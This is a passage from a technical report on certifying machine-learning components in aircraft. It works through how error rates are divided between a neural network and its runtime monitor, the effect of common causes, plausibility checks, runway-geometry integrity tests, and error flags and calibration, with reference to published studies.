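This sum reaches $2 \times 10^{-4}$ when $r$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the sum is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and uses half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 as the tolerance for testing, which leads to a test set of about 26,400 independent images. The earlier assessment used a cruder approximation and allowed a miss probability of 0.19 with a threshold of 5 images out of 12. The exact formula gives a failure probability of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ for those values, twice the objective.

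On these figures, a detector that misses one image in ten can meet an objective of two failures in 10,000. But the calculation assumes that misses are independent, whereas successive images show the same sign in the same light. If the misses always came together, a network with $r = 0.1$ would fail on 10% of signs, which is 500 times the objective. Even with much weaker clustering, glare that hid the sign in all 12 images on 2 occasions in 10,000 would use up the whole allowance.

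Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify on realistic sequences of images. This is a fair answer as long as the developer also tests the requirement for the whole taxi operation. A team that tested only the per-image figure could pass with a detector that regularly misses the same signs. Pai also leaves false detections out of the model, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic.

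### Dividing the rate between network and monitor

A monitor lets the network be wrong more often than the limit allows, as long as the monitor catches enough of the errors. Let $p$ be the network's rate of wrong outputs per flight hour. Let $c$ be the share of these errors that defeat the network and the monitor through a *common cause*, such as a faulty sensor that both rely on. The monitor misses all of those. Of the remaining errors, it misses a share $m$. The rate of undetected wrong outputs is then

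$$p \times [\,m(1-c) + c\,].$$

In the invented example, $p$ is $10^{-3}$ per hour and the limit is $10^{-7}$ per hour. If there are no common causes, $c = 0$ and the formula reduces to $p \times m$, so the monitor can miss at most 1 error in 10,000 and still meet the limit. If $c$ is 1%, the rate is at least $10^{-3} \times 0.01 = 10^{-5}$ per hour however good the monitor is, which is a hundred times the limit.

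| Share of errors with a common cause ($c$) | Errors the monitor may miss among the rest ($m$) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.009% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | None |
| 1% | Cannot meet the limit |

If $c$ stays at 1%, the designer would do better to improve the network. If the network were wrong only $5 \times 10^{-6}$ times per hour, the monitor could miss about 1 error in 100 and still meet the limit. Alternatively, the designer could remove the common cause, usually by giving the monitor its own source of information.

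The formula covers only wrong outputs from the network. A wrong distance supplied by the fallback would also reach the pilots, so the designer has to reserve part of the $10^{-7}$ for it or show that its contribution is negligible.

### Finding the common causes

Dalla Corte lists three methods that safety engineers already use to search for common causes in conventional systems. Zonal safety analysis covers equipment installed close together, particular risk analysis covers events such as a fire that can damage several systems, and common mode analysis covers shared weaknesses such as the same design error in two units.

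In the landing-distance example, the most obvious common cause is a plausible but false aircraft weight that both the network and the monitor read. An outdated report of the runway's condition would have the same effect. The network and the monitor may also run on the same processor. The monitor's limits may also come from the same landing tests as the training data, so neither would reflect conditions that those tests left out.

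Using several networks does not remove the problem. Dalla Corte gives a formula for a majority vote among independent models. If three models are each wrong on 1% of inputs, the formula predicts that the majority will be wrong on only about 0.03%. But if all three shared one in ten of their errors, those shared errors alone would make the majority wrong on 0.1% of inputs. He warns that the formula is optimistic for correlated models, and quotes EASA's advice that applicants who duplicate a function should check that the errors are uncorrelated.

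Paul and colleagues require all three of their networks to disagree before the aircraft announces a failure, so two networks giving the same wrong answer would prevent the announcement. They do not estimate how often this might happen. They also leave open how to assign a failure probability to a network, so nobody can yet compare their design with the limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour for a Catastrophic failure.

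### Limiting false alarms

The monitor also needs a limit on false alarms. Each one takes the function away from the crew, so the limit should come from the failure condition for losing the function. Dalla Corte includes the monitor's own errors in the hazard assessment, counting a blocked good input as lost guidance and an unsuitable input let through as misleading guidance.

Suppose that losing the predicted landing distance is Minor, with a limit of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. For one-hour flights, this allows a loss on 1 approach in 1,000. A monitor that wrongly rejects 1 correct prediction in 1,000 can exceed this limit because it makes 600 decisions in each approach. If its false alarms were independent, it would raise at least one on 45% of approaches. The network is wrong on only 1 approach in 1,000, so the pilots would see a false alarm on about 450 approaches for each approach with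 a real error, and would probably stop paying attention to the alarms.

To keep false alarms to 1 approach in 1,000, the monitor could wrongly reject only about 1 prediction in 600,000. The limit would be easier to meet if false alarms clustered, because several would fall in the same approach. Waiting for repeated alarms before switching would also reduce interruptions, but would leave a wrong distance on display for longer. The requirement should therefore limit the number of affected approaches, which is what matters to the crew.

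### Whether a good monitor lets a weaker network fly

In conventional systems, engineers can divide the assurance levels between parts, as well as the error rate. Dalla Corte explains that a part may have a lower level if independence, redundancy or monitoring ensures that no single failure or development error can lead directly to the failure condition. For the Hazardous landing-distance failure, the monitor could be at level B and the network at a lower level.

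Dmitriev and colleagues applied a similar idea to a network that recognises airport signs. They first showed how such a system could meet level D, and later raised it to level C by using two redundant, dissimilar networks. The rationale is that both networks must be wrong before a wrong answer gets through. The amount of protection depends on $c$, because both may still fail on the same faded or snow-covered sign.

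Under Issue 02, EASA does not accept such reductions for the network, so Dalla Corte gives the helicopter network level C, the full level for a Major failure. Paul and colleagues likewise keep the runway perception function at level A despite its three channels. On this view, the landing-distance network would need level B, which EASA does not yet accept under Issue 02. An applicant would have to make the failure less severe, for example by requiring the crew to compare the prediction with a conventionally calculated distance before relying on it. Proposed Issue 03 may change this position, so anyone planning to use it would need to check.

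One objection to giving monitors more credit is that some of them are learned. Dalla Corte describes a second network that scores how closely an input resembles the intended data. This approach doesn't need an expert to choose the right parameters, but it adds another learned component with its own training data and unknown errors. A developer who cannot produce level B evidence for the main network is unlikely to produce it for the monitor.

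Conventional monitors avoid that difficulty but often use the same inputs as the network. The monitor in Dalla Corte's helicopter system checks, among other things, that the ground speed is between 120 and 160 knots. A false reading of 125 passes this check even if the true speed is 155.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that these are faults of particular monitors and a designer can build a conventional monitor with its own source of information. Paul and colleagues take a step toward this by comparing the networks' answers in the flight management system, which developers can certify under the existing standards. The monitor then catches the errors that the second source exposes, and the designer counts the remaining shared errors in $c$.

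This reply justifies giving a monitor credit in the error calculation. It is a weaker argument for lowering the network's assurance level, because the calculation also depends on the network's error rate $p$, and less rigorous development gives less reason to believe the stated rate. If the landing-distance network were wrong $10^{-2}$ times per hour instead of the stated $10^{-3}$, the monitor could miss at most 1 error in 100,000, and a monitor designed to miss 1 in 10,000 would let through ten times as many errors as allowed. A cautious applicant would therefore keep the network at its full assurance level and use the monitor to reduce the remaining risk.

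### Writing requirements that can be tested

The invented example leads to the following requirements. A prediction is "too short" if it is more than 10% below the true landing distance, and "correct" if it is within 10% of that distance.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| In each runway condition in the operational design domain, the network shall start a run of predictions that are too short no more than once per 1,000 flight hours. | Replay approaches with known landing distances, separately for each runway condition, and count the runs. |
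| The monitor shall accept a prediction from no more than 1 in 10,000 of these runs, including runs with a cause that also affects the monitor. | Give the monitor known wrong predictions, with shared faults represented as often as they are expected in service. |
| If an error in any single sensor makes a prediction too short, the monitor shall reject the prediction. | Falsify each sensor reading in turn, keeping it within its normal range. |
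| The monitor shall reject correct predictions on no more than 1 approach in 1,000. | Replay approaches on which every prediction is correct and count those with a rejection. |
| When the monitor rejects a prediction, the display shall remove the network's distance within 1 second. | Insert a wrong prediction and time the removal. |
| If the monitor stops running, the display shall remove the network's distance within 1 second and tell the crew that it is unavailable. | Stop the monitor during a replayed approach. |

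The 1-in-10,000 limit applies to $m(1-c)+c$ as a whole, so a developer must include common causes in the calculation. Showing that a monitor meets the limit takes a very large number of test errors.

Requirements for a runtime monitor are often impossible to test because they leave the error undefined, as in "The monitor shall detect erroneous landing distances." A tester cannot tell which distances are erroneous or how many the monitor may miss. A better version is "The monitor shall reject at least 9,999 of every 10,000 landing distances that are more than 10% too short."

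Another mistake is to leave out the size of a difference. Paul and colleagues do this when they require an announcement if three lateral corrections "disagree for 10 consecutive cycles." Read literally, this means any difference counts as disagreement, so the announcement could trigger on nearly every landing. With a threshold of 1 metre, invented here as an example, the condition could become "when each of the three lateral positions differs from both of the others by more than 1 metre for 10 consecutive cycles."

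The third is to ask for independence without saying what the monitor and the network must not share, as in "The monitor shall be independent of the network." A supplier could claim to comply by running the monitor as a separate program on the same processor, using the same weight reading. The corrected requirement is specific: "The monitor shall use a different processor, power supply and source of aircraft weight from the network, and its limits shall not come from the network's training data."

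## Plausibility checks on inputs and outputs

The hazard assessment requires the invented landing-distance monitor to accept no more than one in every 10,000 runs of predictions that are too short. A plausibility check accepts every value inside its limits, so the largest error it can miss depends on how closely those limits follow the correct answer. The simplest checks compare one value with fixed limits. More demanding ones calculate new limits for each prediction from a table, the known shape of a runway or a second source.

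### Range limits

A range check compares one value with a fixed minimum and maximum. An input check catches faults that produce impossible readings, such as a broken sensor that reports a weight of zero. An output check catches answers that would be wrong under any permitted conditions. Designers can take the input limits from the operational design domain and the output limits from the smallest and largest correct answers in that domain.

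These limits have to be wide, so most wrong outputs pass. If the landing-distance network covers landings that need between 700 and 3,000 metres, the check must accept any distance in that range. It would accept a prediction of 700 metres for an aircraft that needs 1,620 metres, even though that prediction is 57% too short.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes range checks on a network used to steer an aircraft along the runway centreline as it taxis. The network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between its direction and the centreline). A simple controller turns these estimates into steering commands. A monitor called R2U2 checks its rules, typically once or ten times a second. One rule requires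 the estimated cross-track error to be less than 30 in either direction. The limit has no unit, and the paper gives the network's output in metres but its safety thresholds in feet. Since 30 feet is only about 9 metres, anyone who reuses the rule must establish the unit first.

SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI), the program used to set the limits, simulates many taxi runs from different starting positions and headings and builds a statistical model of how far the aircraft strays from the centreline. It then chooses further runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts, where the model must be most detailed. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) turns that boundary into a rule that the starting position and heading must together lie inside a shape, such as an ellipse, that encloses the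 safe starts. This rule can reject a large offset combined with a large heading error even when each would be acceptable alone.

### Rate of change

A rate check compares a value with an earlier one and rejects a change that is too fast. It catches sudden errors, such as a bad estimate from a single unclear image. It misses slow drift and errors present since the first prediction.

The limit on how fast an estimate may change can be calculated from how the aircraft moves. He et al. limit the taxi speed to 5 metres per second and the heading error to 10 degrees, so the aircraft moves sideways at no more than $5 \times \sin 10° = 0.87$ metres per second. If two cross-track estimates made one second apart differ by 3 metres, at least one of them is wrong. The working limit has to be somewhat above 0.87 metres per second to allow for ordinary noise in the estimates.

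The designer also has to decide which earlier value to compare each prediction with. Suppose the predicted landing distance jumps from 1,620 to 1,400 metres and stays there. A monitor that uses the immediately preceding prediction rejects the first 1,400 but wrongly accepts the second. A monitor that uses the last accepted prediction keeps rejecting 1,400, but it would also reject every prediction after a correct jump, such as one caused by a new report of a wet runway. The rule should therefore reject a jump only if no change in the inputs can explain it.

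### Agreement with earlier outputs

A longer history can reveal problems that two successive values cannot. R2U2's rules are written in *temporal logic*, a notation for stating when conditions must hold and for how long. One rule from He and Schumann is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\neg H_{10\,\mathrm{s}}\,(\mathrm{cte} > \theta \;\wedge\; \mathrm{he} > 0).$$

Here cte is the cross-track error, he is the heading error, and $H_{10\,\mathrm{s}}$ means "throughout the last 10 seconds". The rule fails if the aircraft has been more than $\theta$ right of the centreline and pointing further right for 10 continuous seconds. Other rules fail if the network's outputs don't change for too long, or if the cross-track error oscillates, which the monitor detects with a Fourier transform.

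The same notation lets the monitor ignore brief violations. He and colleagues allow the heading output to leave the ±10 degree range for less than 2 seconds, and suggest a limit of three such excursions in 20 seconds. He and Schumann tolerate short violations of nearly all their rules because the monitor would otherwise raise too many false alarms.

However, the aircraft keeps moving during the wait. At 5 metres per second with a heading error of 10 degrees, it drifts 8.7 metres sideways in 10 seconds, about 70% of the 40-foot (12.2-metre) deviation that the researchers use as a safety threshold in many of their tests. Designers should therefore base the waiting time on the distance available as well as the false-alarm rate.

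A frozen output needs more care in the landing-distance example, where a constant prediction is suspicious only if the inputs have changed.

None of these history checks catches a constant error. The taxi controller steers until the network's estimate puts the aircraft on the centreline. If that estimate is always 5 metres off to one side, the aircraft will roll along 5 metres from the centreline while the network outputs an offset of zero, which is in range, steady and free of oscillation.

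### What the taxi tests measured

All the taxi results come from the X-Plane flight simulator. He and colleagues counted a run as successful if the cross-track error stayed below a threshold throughout. Almost no runs met a threshold of 30 feet, about half met 40 feet, and all met 50 feet. Runs that started to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than those that started to the right.

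With a threshold of 40 feet, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than the training images, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow appeared on the runway. He and Schumann use this finding to set a rule that permits operation only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. They report that performance drops after 2 p.m., so the rule still allows half an hour of weaker performance.

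They also simulated dirt on the camera lens by blacking out part of the image. One network performed very well overall but failed when the dirt covered certain areas. A second network was worse overall but less sensitive to the dirt's position. Their monitor switches to the second network when it detects dirt in one of the first network's weak areas. This avoids shutting down the system for every speck, but it depends on a separate program to find the dirt. Other rules test the brightness and fuzziness of the image. In He and Schumann's 2023 version of the paper, an example rule switches networks only if image quality has been poor for 10 seconds and the new network has been inactive for the previous 20, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

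These experiments measure how well the network steers the aircraft and help set the monitor's limits. They don't show how many wrong outputs the monitor catches, because none of the three papers reports the monitor's missed detections or false alarms. R2U2 can also use Bayesian networks to calculate the probability of a fault from several uncertain signs, but He and colleagues did not use them in their 2022 study. The rules in the 2024 list are all logical conditions that either hold or fail.

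### Limits from a landing-distance table

Physical laws can give tighter limits than a fixed range because they take the current inputs into account. An aircraft that touches down at speed $v$ and never slows by more than $a$ needs at least $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 70 metres per second and a maximum deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, that is 817 metres. But few landings use full braking throughout, so a prediction of 820 metres could pass this check when the aircraft needs 1,620 metres, which would make the prediction 49% too short.

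A table of known landing distances is more useful, even if it is coarse. If distance always rises with weight, and a hypothetical table gives 1,500 metres at 60 tonnes and 1,620 metres at 65 tonnes, then a 62-tonne aircraft must need a distance between those two values. The monitor finds the two table weights on either side of the current weight and rejects any prediction below the distance for the lighter one, here 1,500 metres.

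A prediction of 1,430 metres therefore fails. Any prediction that passes is at least 1,500 metres, while the true distance is at most 1,620, so the prediction can understate the truth by no more than

$$\frac{1{,}620 - 1{,}500}{1{,}620} = 7.4\%.$$

The check rules out the hazard, which is an understatement of more than 10%. If the cell instead ran from 1,500 to 1,800 metres, an accepted prediction could be $300/1{,}800 = 16.7\%$ too short, and the check would no longer be enough. To guarantee the 10% limit, the shorter distance in each cell must be at least 90% of the longer one. A short program can confirm this for every cell in the table before the aircraft flies, so the developer doesn't have to test the monitor on tens of thousands of wrong predictions to show that it catches this kind of error.

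A designer with a wide cell can divide it or raise the limit to 90% of the longer distance, which is 1,620 metres in the cell that ends at 1,800. The higher limit restores the guarantee but causes false alarms, because the check would reject a correct prediction of 1,550 metres for a light aircraft.

False alarms can occur in the narrow cell too. If the true distance is 1,510 metres, a prediction of 1,490 is well within the 10% tolerance, but the monitor rejects it because it is below the 1,500-metre limit. The designer could lower the limit to 1,458 metres, which is 90% of the table's longer distance of 1,620, and still exclude the hazard, but the guarantee would then fail if that table distance were even slightly too low. With the limit at 1,500, the true distance can reach 1,667 metres before an accepted prediction is more than 10% too short, so the table distance can be about 3% too low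 without breaking the guarantee.

The table check also needs correct inputs. If the weight reading is 62 tonnes but the aircraft weighs 70, the true distance is about 1,740 metres at the same rate of increase. The monitor uses the wrong table cell and would accept a prediction of 1,500 metres, which is 14% too short. In the formula from the hazard assessment, the table check reduces the monitor's ordinary missed detections, $m$, to zero, but it does not reduce the common causes, $c$.

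Landing distance depends on more than weight, so each cell in a real table must cover a range of values for several inputs. The cell's lower limit is the distance with every input at its most favourable end, and its upper limit is the distance with every input at its least favourable end. With five inputs that contribute equally, each could change the distance by only about 2.1% across a cell before the combined change exceeded the allowance, so the table needs many more cells. The designer must also know whether each input lengthens or shortens the distance. A tailwind, for example, lengthens it.

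### Building the limit into the network

Developers can use the same reasoning during training so that the network never underestimates. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) does this for functions that never decrease when any input rises, and mentions braking distance as one possible application.

Their method also divides the inputs into cells. Let $f$ be the true function, $g$ the network, $a$ the corner of a cell where every input is lowest and $b$ the corner where every input is highest. The network must satisfy $g(a) \geq f(b)$, so its output at the low corner must already be at least the true value at the high corner. If the network never decreases either, then for every input $x$ in the cell

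$$g(x) \geq g(a) \geq f(b) \geq f(x).$$

In the landing-distance example, the network would have to predict at least 1,620 metres for a weight of 60 tonnes. Every prediction in the cell would then be at least 1,620 metres, which is enough for any aircraft in it.

Gauffriau and colleagues make the network non-decreasing by allowing no negative weights and using only layer functions that never decrease. Their training penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. After training, they check the condition for every cell, and if any cell fails, they enlarge the network and train again. To limit the number of cells, they start with one and keep halving cells along every input until the function changes little across each one. The number of cells can still grow very quickly as inputs are added, so the method suits only functions with a moderate number of inputs.

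They tested it on an aircraft simulation with six inputs and one output, trained on 150,000 examples. The onboard software compares this output with a threshold to decide whether it is safe to start an action. An overestimate makes the action less frequent but never unsafe. The errors below are in the output's units, which the paper does not name.

| Network | Typical error (root mean square) | Tests with no underestimate | Guaranteed? |
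|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Trained with 300 added to every answer | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Trained to satisfy the condition in every cell | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |

The guarantee makes the typical error more than 90 times larger. Most of the increase comes from the width of the cells, since the true value rises by an average of 262.7 from one corner of a cell to the other. Adding 300 to every answer gives almost the same error but no guarantee. The comparison doesn't show whether a smaller addition would also have avoided every underestimate in the tests. Gauffriau and colleagues call the results acceptable for their application. For landing distances, such an overestimate could lead a crew to divert from a runway that was long enough.

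The ban on negative weights can also limit what a network can represent. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proposes a more flexible design that takes the smallest output from several non-decreasing networks.

A runtime check lets developers keep the accurate network and reject only its bad predictions. If it runs on separate hardware, it can also catch a hardware fault that corrupts the output, which a guarantee about the trained weights doesn't cover. Both methods fail if the true function sometimes decreases or if the inputs are wrong.

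### Testing runway corners against the runway's shape

For camera images, a known shape can be used in place of the table. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) study a network that locates the four corners of a runway during an approach. They adapt Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring, in which a satellite-navigation receiver uses signals from more satellites than it needs to find its position, so that it can test whether the signals agree.

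For each corner, the network predicts a horizontal and a vertical position in the image, each with a standard deviation that expresses its uncertainty. The check then works as follows:

1. The software looks up the real coordinates of the corners.
2. It finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear in the image from that position.
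4. It compares these calculated points with the predicted ones. The differences are called *residuals*.

The four runway corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two extra coordinates make the check possible. If one corner is badly wrong, usually no aircraft position and orientation would make a runway of the known shape look like that, so the residuals are large.

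To judge how large is too large, the software divides each residual $r_i$ by its predicted standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and adds the squares:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

If the errors follow the normal distributions that the network predicts, $s$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each leftover number. The probability that $s$ exceeds a threshold $T$ for a good set of corners is then $e^{-T/2}$. A designer who accepts one false alarm in 100,000 images would set $T$ at about 23.

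The paper's printed algorithm contradicts its text. According to the text, the corners should be rejected when $s$ exceeds the threshold. The algorithm instead calculates the probability density at $s$ and rejects the corners when the density is high. The density is highest when $s$ is small, so anyone who implements the algorithm as printed would reject the most consistent corners and accept the inconsistent ones.

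Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 images from LARD, a public runway dataset, and tested them on 1,261 others. They cropped each image around the runway, as if an earlier program had already found it. The network they used to test the monitor had an average error of 0.80 pixels. On the test images, the distribution of $s$ closely matched the theory.

They then simulated a mistake they describe as common, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. In a plot, the values of $s$ for these faulty cases are clearly separated from the normal ones. They don't give a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the threshold. They tested only one size of fault, so the result doesn't show whether the check would detect an error of 20 metres.

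The check depends on the predicted uncertainties. Valentin and colleagues found them slightly too small and suggested enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the true spread is 20% larger throughout, a threshold of 23 would produce about 34 times as many false alarms as intended without that correction. Enlarging the uncertainties too much makes the check less sensitive, as Valentin and colleagues explain, but they also recommend erring slightly toward larger uncertainties to keep the check sensitive, which contradicts their explanation.

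The errors may also not follow a normal distribution. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) trained an addition to existing networks that locate points in images. It estimates the uncertainty of each point without changing the networks' predictions. On COCO, a general collection of photographs, the best fit was a distribution in which large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. If errors on runway images were distributed similarly, a threshold that assumed normal errors would cause extra false alarms. Developers would need to check this on images from the intended runways.

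Valentin and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness. If the errors in all four corners are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit another aircraft position exactly, and the residuals don't reveal the fault. For example, if every corner shifts sideways by nearly the same amount, the picture looks almost the same as it would from an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction.

### How much error can remain

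A navigation system also needs a figure for the largest error that its check might miss, like the 7.4% in the table example. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate this figure, the *protection level*, for the runway-corner method. For each direction,

$$\mathrm{PL} = g\,\lambda + k\,\sigma.$$

The factor $g$ is how far the worst kind of fault moves the estimated position per unit of residual it produces. The quantity $\lambda$ is the size of fault that the check could still miss with the permitted probability. The second term allows for ordinary noise, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the position estimate and $k$ is a multiplier set by the permitted risk. If the protection level exceeds the largest error that the operation can tolerate, the system reports that it is unavailable and the aircraft uses other instruments.

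Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with random errors of 1 pixel in each coordinate. With four corners, the protection level along the approach was over 700 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres. At 1 kilometre, it was over 400 metres with four corners but below 26 metres with 30 points along the runway. Passing the four-corner check is therefore weak evidence of how far the aircraft is from the runway.

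These figures apply only when a single corner is wrong. With four corners, the method cannot guarantee detection of two faults, because the remaining two corners are not enough to determine the aircraft's position and orientation. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which puts the chance of exactly two failures at about 6 in 100 million. But the mistake in the 2025 study, a misplaced far end of the runway, moves two corners at once. The check detected that mistake, but if such mistakes are common, the true risk of double faults is much higher than this estimate.

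Bruvik and colleagues also note that satellite operators have historical data on faults, while nobody has comparable data for neural networks that locate runway corners. Their 1-in-10,000 rate is an assumption, and they leave measuring the real rate and testing on real images to later work.

### Comparison with an independent source

Comparing the network's output with a second source can catch plausible, steady errors that pass every other check. Only one of He and Schumann's taxi rules does this. It requires the network's position and heading to be close to the navigation system's at the start of the run. Repeating this comparison throughout the taxi would expose the constant 5-metre error described earlier, if the navigation system was accurate enough. He and Schumann do not treat the navigation data as verified, so a disagreement wouldn't show which source was wrong.

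An independent source can also strengthen a geometric check. When Bruvik and colleagues assumed that another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the protection level along the approach at 2 kilometres fell from over 700 metres to below 140 metres. The sideways protection level fell to about 2.5 metres. The calculation treats the orientation as known, so errors in that instrument would matter.

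The system has to compare the camera position with data from other sensors before combining them. Klushyn and colleagues calculate uncertainties for runway corners partly so that aircraft can combine camera positions with such data. A faulty camera position pulls the combined position toward itself, so comparing the two understates the disagreement between the camera and the other sensors.

In the landing-distance example, the monitor most needs a second source for weight. The designer can work backward from the hazard to set the allowed difference between the two weights. An accepted prediction of 1,500 metres becomes hazardous when the true distance exceeds 1,667 metres, which is 47 metres beyond the end of the table cell. Each extra tonne adds 24 metres, so the first weight reading can be at most about 1.9 tonnes too low. If the second source is always accurate to within 0.5 tonnes, the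 monitor can catch any dangerous error in the first reading by rejecting the prediction whenever the second weight is more than 1.4 tonnes above the first. This limit uses the whole margin, so the designer would need narrower cells to allow for errors in the table as well.

The second weight must come from different information. If both values come from the same loading sheet, they will agree even when the sheet is wrong. The designer could compare the loading-sheet weight with an estimate based on in-flight measurements.

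These calculations lead to the following requirements for the invented system:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| In every table cell, the shortest distance shall be at least 90% of the longest. | Check every cell with a program. |
| The monitor shall reject a prediction below the shortest distance in the cell that contains the current inputs. | In every cell, submit predictions 1 metre above and 1 metre below the limit. |
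| The monitor shall reject the prediction if the second weight exceeds the first by more than 1.4 tonnes. | Lower the first reading in small steps and record when rejection begins. |
| The two weights shall not depend on the same sensor or loading record. | Trace both values back to their original measurements. |

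## Error flags from the network itself

An error flag comes from the learned component itself, unlike a plausibility check. Engineers use the term for two signals. A *status flag* marks a fault that ordinary code can recognise, such as an invalid input, a numerical overflow or a failed memory check. A *trust flag* estimates from the network's behaviour whether its answer is likely to be wrong. Requirements should specify which kind is needed, because a supplier could satisfy "the component shall output an error flag" with a memory check alone.

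### Specifying a status flag

The invented landing-distance network could use five status values:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Not computed (default) | The component has not finished a prediction for the latest inputs |
| Invalid input | An input is absent, is not a number or lies outside its permitted range |
| Computation fault | A calculation overflowed or gave a result that is not a number |
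| Memory fault | The stored weights no longer match their checksum |
| No fault found | Every check ran and passed for this prediction |

The component sets the flag to "not computed" before each prediction and changes it to "no fault found" only as its last step. If the code stops halfway, the flag stays at "not computed" and the receiver rejects the distance.

"No fault found" should also have a bit pattern that a dead or restarting component is unlikely to send. ARINC 429, a data-bus standard for aircraft, reserves two bits of each message for its status. Two zeros mean a failure warning for binary numbers but normal operation for on/off data, so a faulty component that sends only zeros would appear to be working normally if it reports on/off data.

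A missing flag or a value that isn't in the table counts as a fault. To expose stale flags, the component gives each prediction a number and attaches the same number to its flag. The receiver rejects the distance if the numbers differ or stop increasing. Testers can check these rules by stopping the component mid-prediction, replaying an old flag and altering one stored weight.

Some faults leave no visible sign in the network's output. An overflow can lead to a "not a number" value, and some ways of coding the step that replaces negative values with zero also replace this value with zero. The network then produces an ordinary-looking distance from corrupted data. The software therefore has to test each layer's sums before that step or read the processor's exception flags. Memory checks can also detect a fault late. If the software takes 60 seconds to check all the weights, it can release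 about 60 predictions made with a damaged weight before the flag changes.

None of these checks tests whether the predicted distance is right. A network can predict 1,430 metres for an aircraft that needs 1,620 even when its inputs are valid, its weights are intact and nothing overflows. The status is then "no fault found", which is why the words "valid" and "correct" don't appear in the table. Software that accepted predictions on the basis of this status would also accept every error the network learned in training.

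### Confidence scores and calibration

Trust flags are meant to catch such errors. Dario and colleagues sort them by what they use: a confidence score, an uncertainty estimate, the network's internal values, or the consistency of its outputs. The plausibility checks already cover output consistency. They argue that developers should judge flags by whether they catch wrong predictions. Testing only whether a flag finds unusual inputs is misleading, because a network can be right about an unusual input and wrong about a familiar one.

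Confidence scores suit networks that choose between categories. The network computes a score $v_i$ for each category, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}.$$

The software raises the flag if the largest $p_i$ is below a threshold. For example, if a network gives an object in the sky 0.7 for helicopter, 0.2 for aeroplane and 0.1 for background, the software would raise the flag at a threshold of 0.9.

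These numbers look like probabilities but may not match how often the network is right. A network is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level. Cima and colleagues note that a 2005 study found neural networks well calibrated, but that later networks were not. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration got worse even as networks made fewer mistakes.

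A common remedy is temperature scaling, which *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes as dividing all the scores by one positive constant $T$. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 give the first category a confidence of 91%, which falls to 69% with $T = 2$. Developers choose $T$ on data kept out of training. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's answers don't change.

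Calibration is an average, however, and it can hide a dangerous group. Suppose an invented network labels the runway surface for the landing-distance calculation, and gives 1,000 of its labels a confidence of 90%:

| Runway images | Labels | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet runways at night | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All others | 960 | 888 | 92.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The network is perfectly calibrated at this level, yet most of its labels for wet runways at night are wrong. A flag with a threshold of 90% would accept all 28 of those errors. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, would not reveal the problem, because it groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, and that gap is zero here. Temperature scaling wouldn't help either, because it applies the same $T$ to every image.

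### Predicted variance

A landing distance is a number, so it has no category scores. The network can instead have a second output, $\sigma$, which estimates the standard deviation of its own error. The runway-corner network of Valentin and colleagues (2025) works this way. If $\mu$ is the prediction and $y$ the true value, the training penalty for normally distributed errors is

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma.$$

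The first term penalises a $\sigma$ that is too small for the error, and the second penalises one that is needlessly large. The formula printed in the paper counts the second term twice. Minimising that formula would make the standard deviations about 29% too small, so it needs correcting before reuse.

In the invented example, a prediction of 1,600 metres is more than 10% too short if the aircraft needs over 1,778 metres, which leaves a margin of 178 metres. A designer who wants the margin to be at least four standard deviations would raise the flag whenever $\sigma$ exceeds 44 metres.

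A calibrated $\sigma$ can still be useless as a flag. If the network predicted a $\sigma$ of 40 metres for every landing, and its errors had that spread overall, $\sigma$ would be calibrated but the flag would never be raised. Valentin and colleagues compare this with forecasting the yearly average chance of rain every day. They therefore also measure *sharpness*, the size of the predicted standard deviations.

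The bigger weakness is that these flags can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Cima and colleagues explain that an uncertainty learned in training is meaningful only for inputs like the training data. Valentin and colleagues warn that their network may be confident and badly wrong on other images, so they added the geometric test of the runway's shape. In *SmOOD*, Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022) measured a similar failure in Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a standard deviation with each prediction. When these models predicted aircraft performance, their median standard deviation was lower on the inputs with large errors than on the rest.

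### Ensembles and dropout

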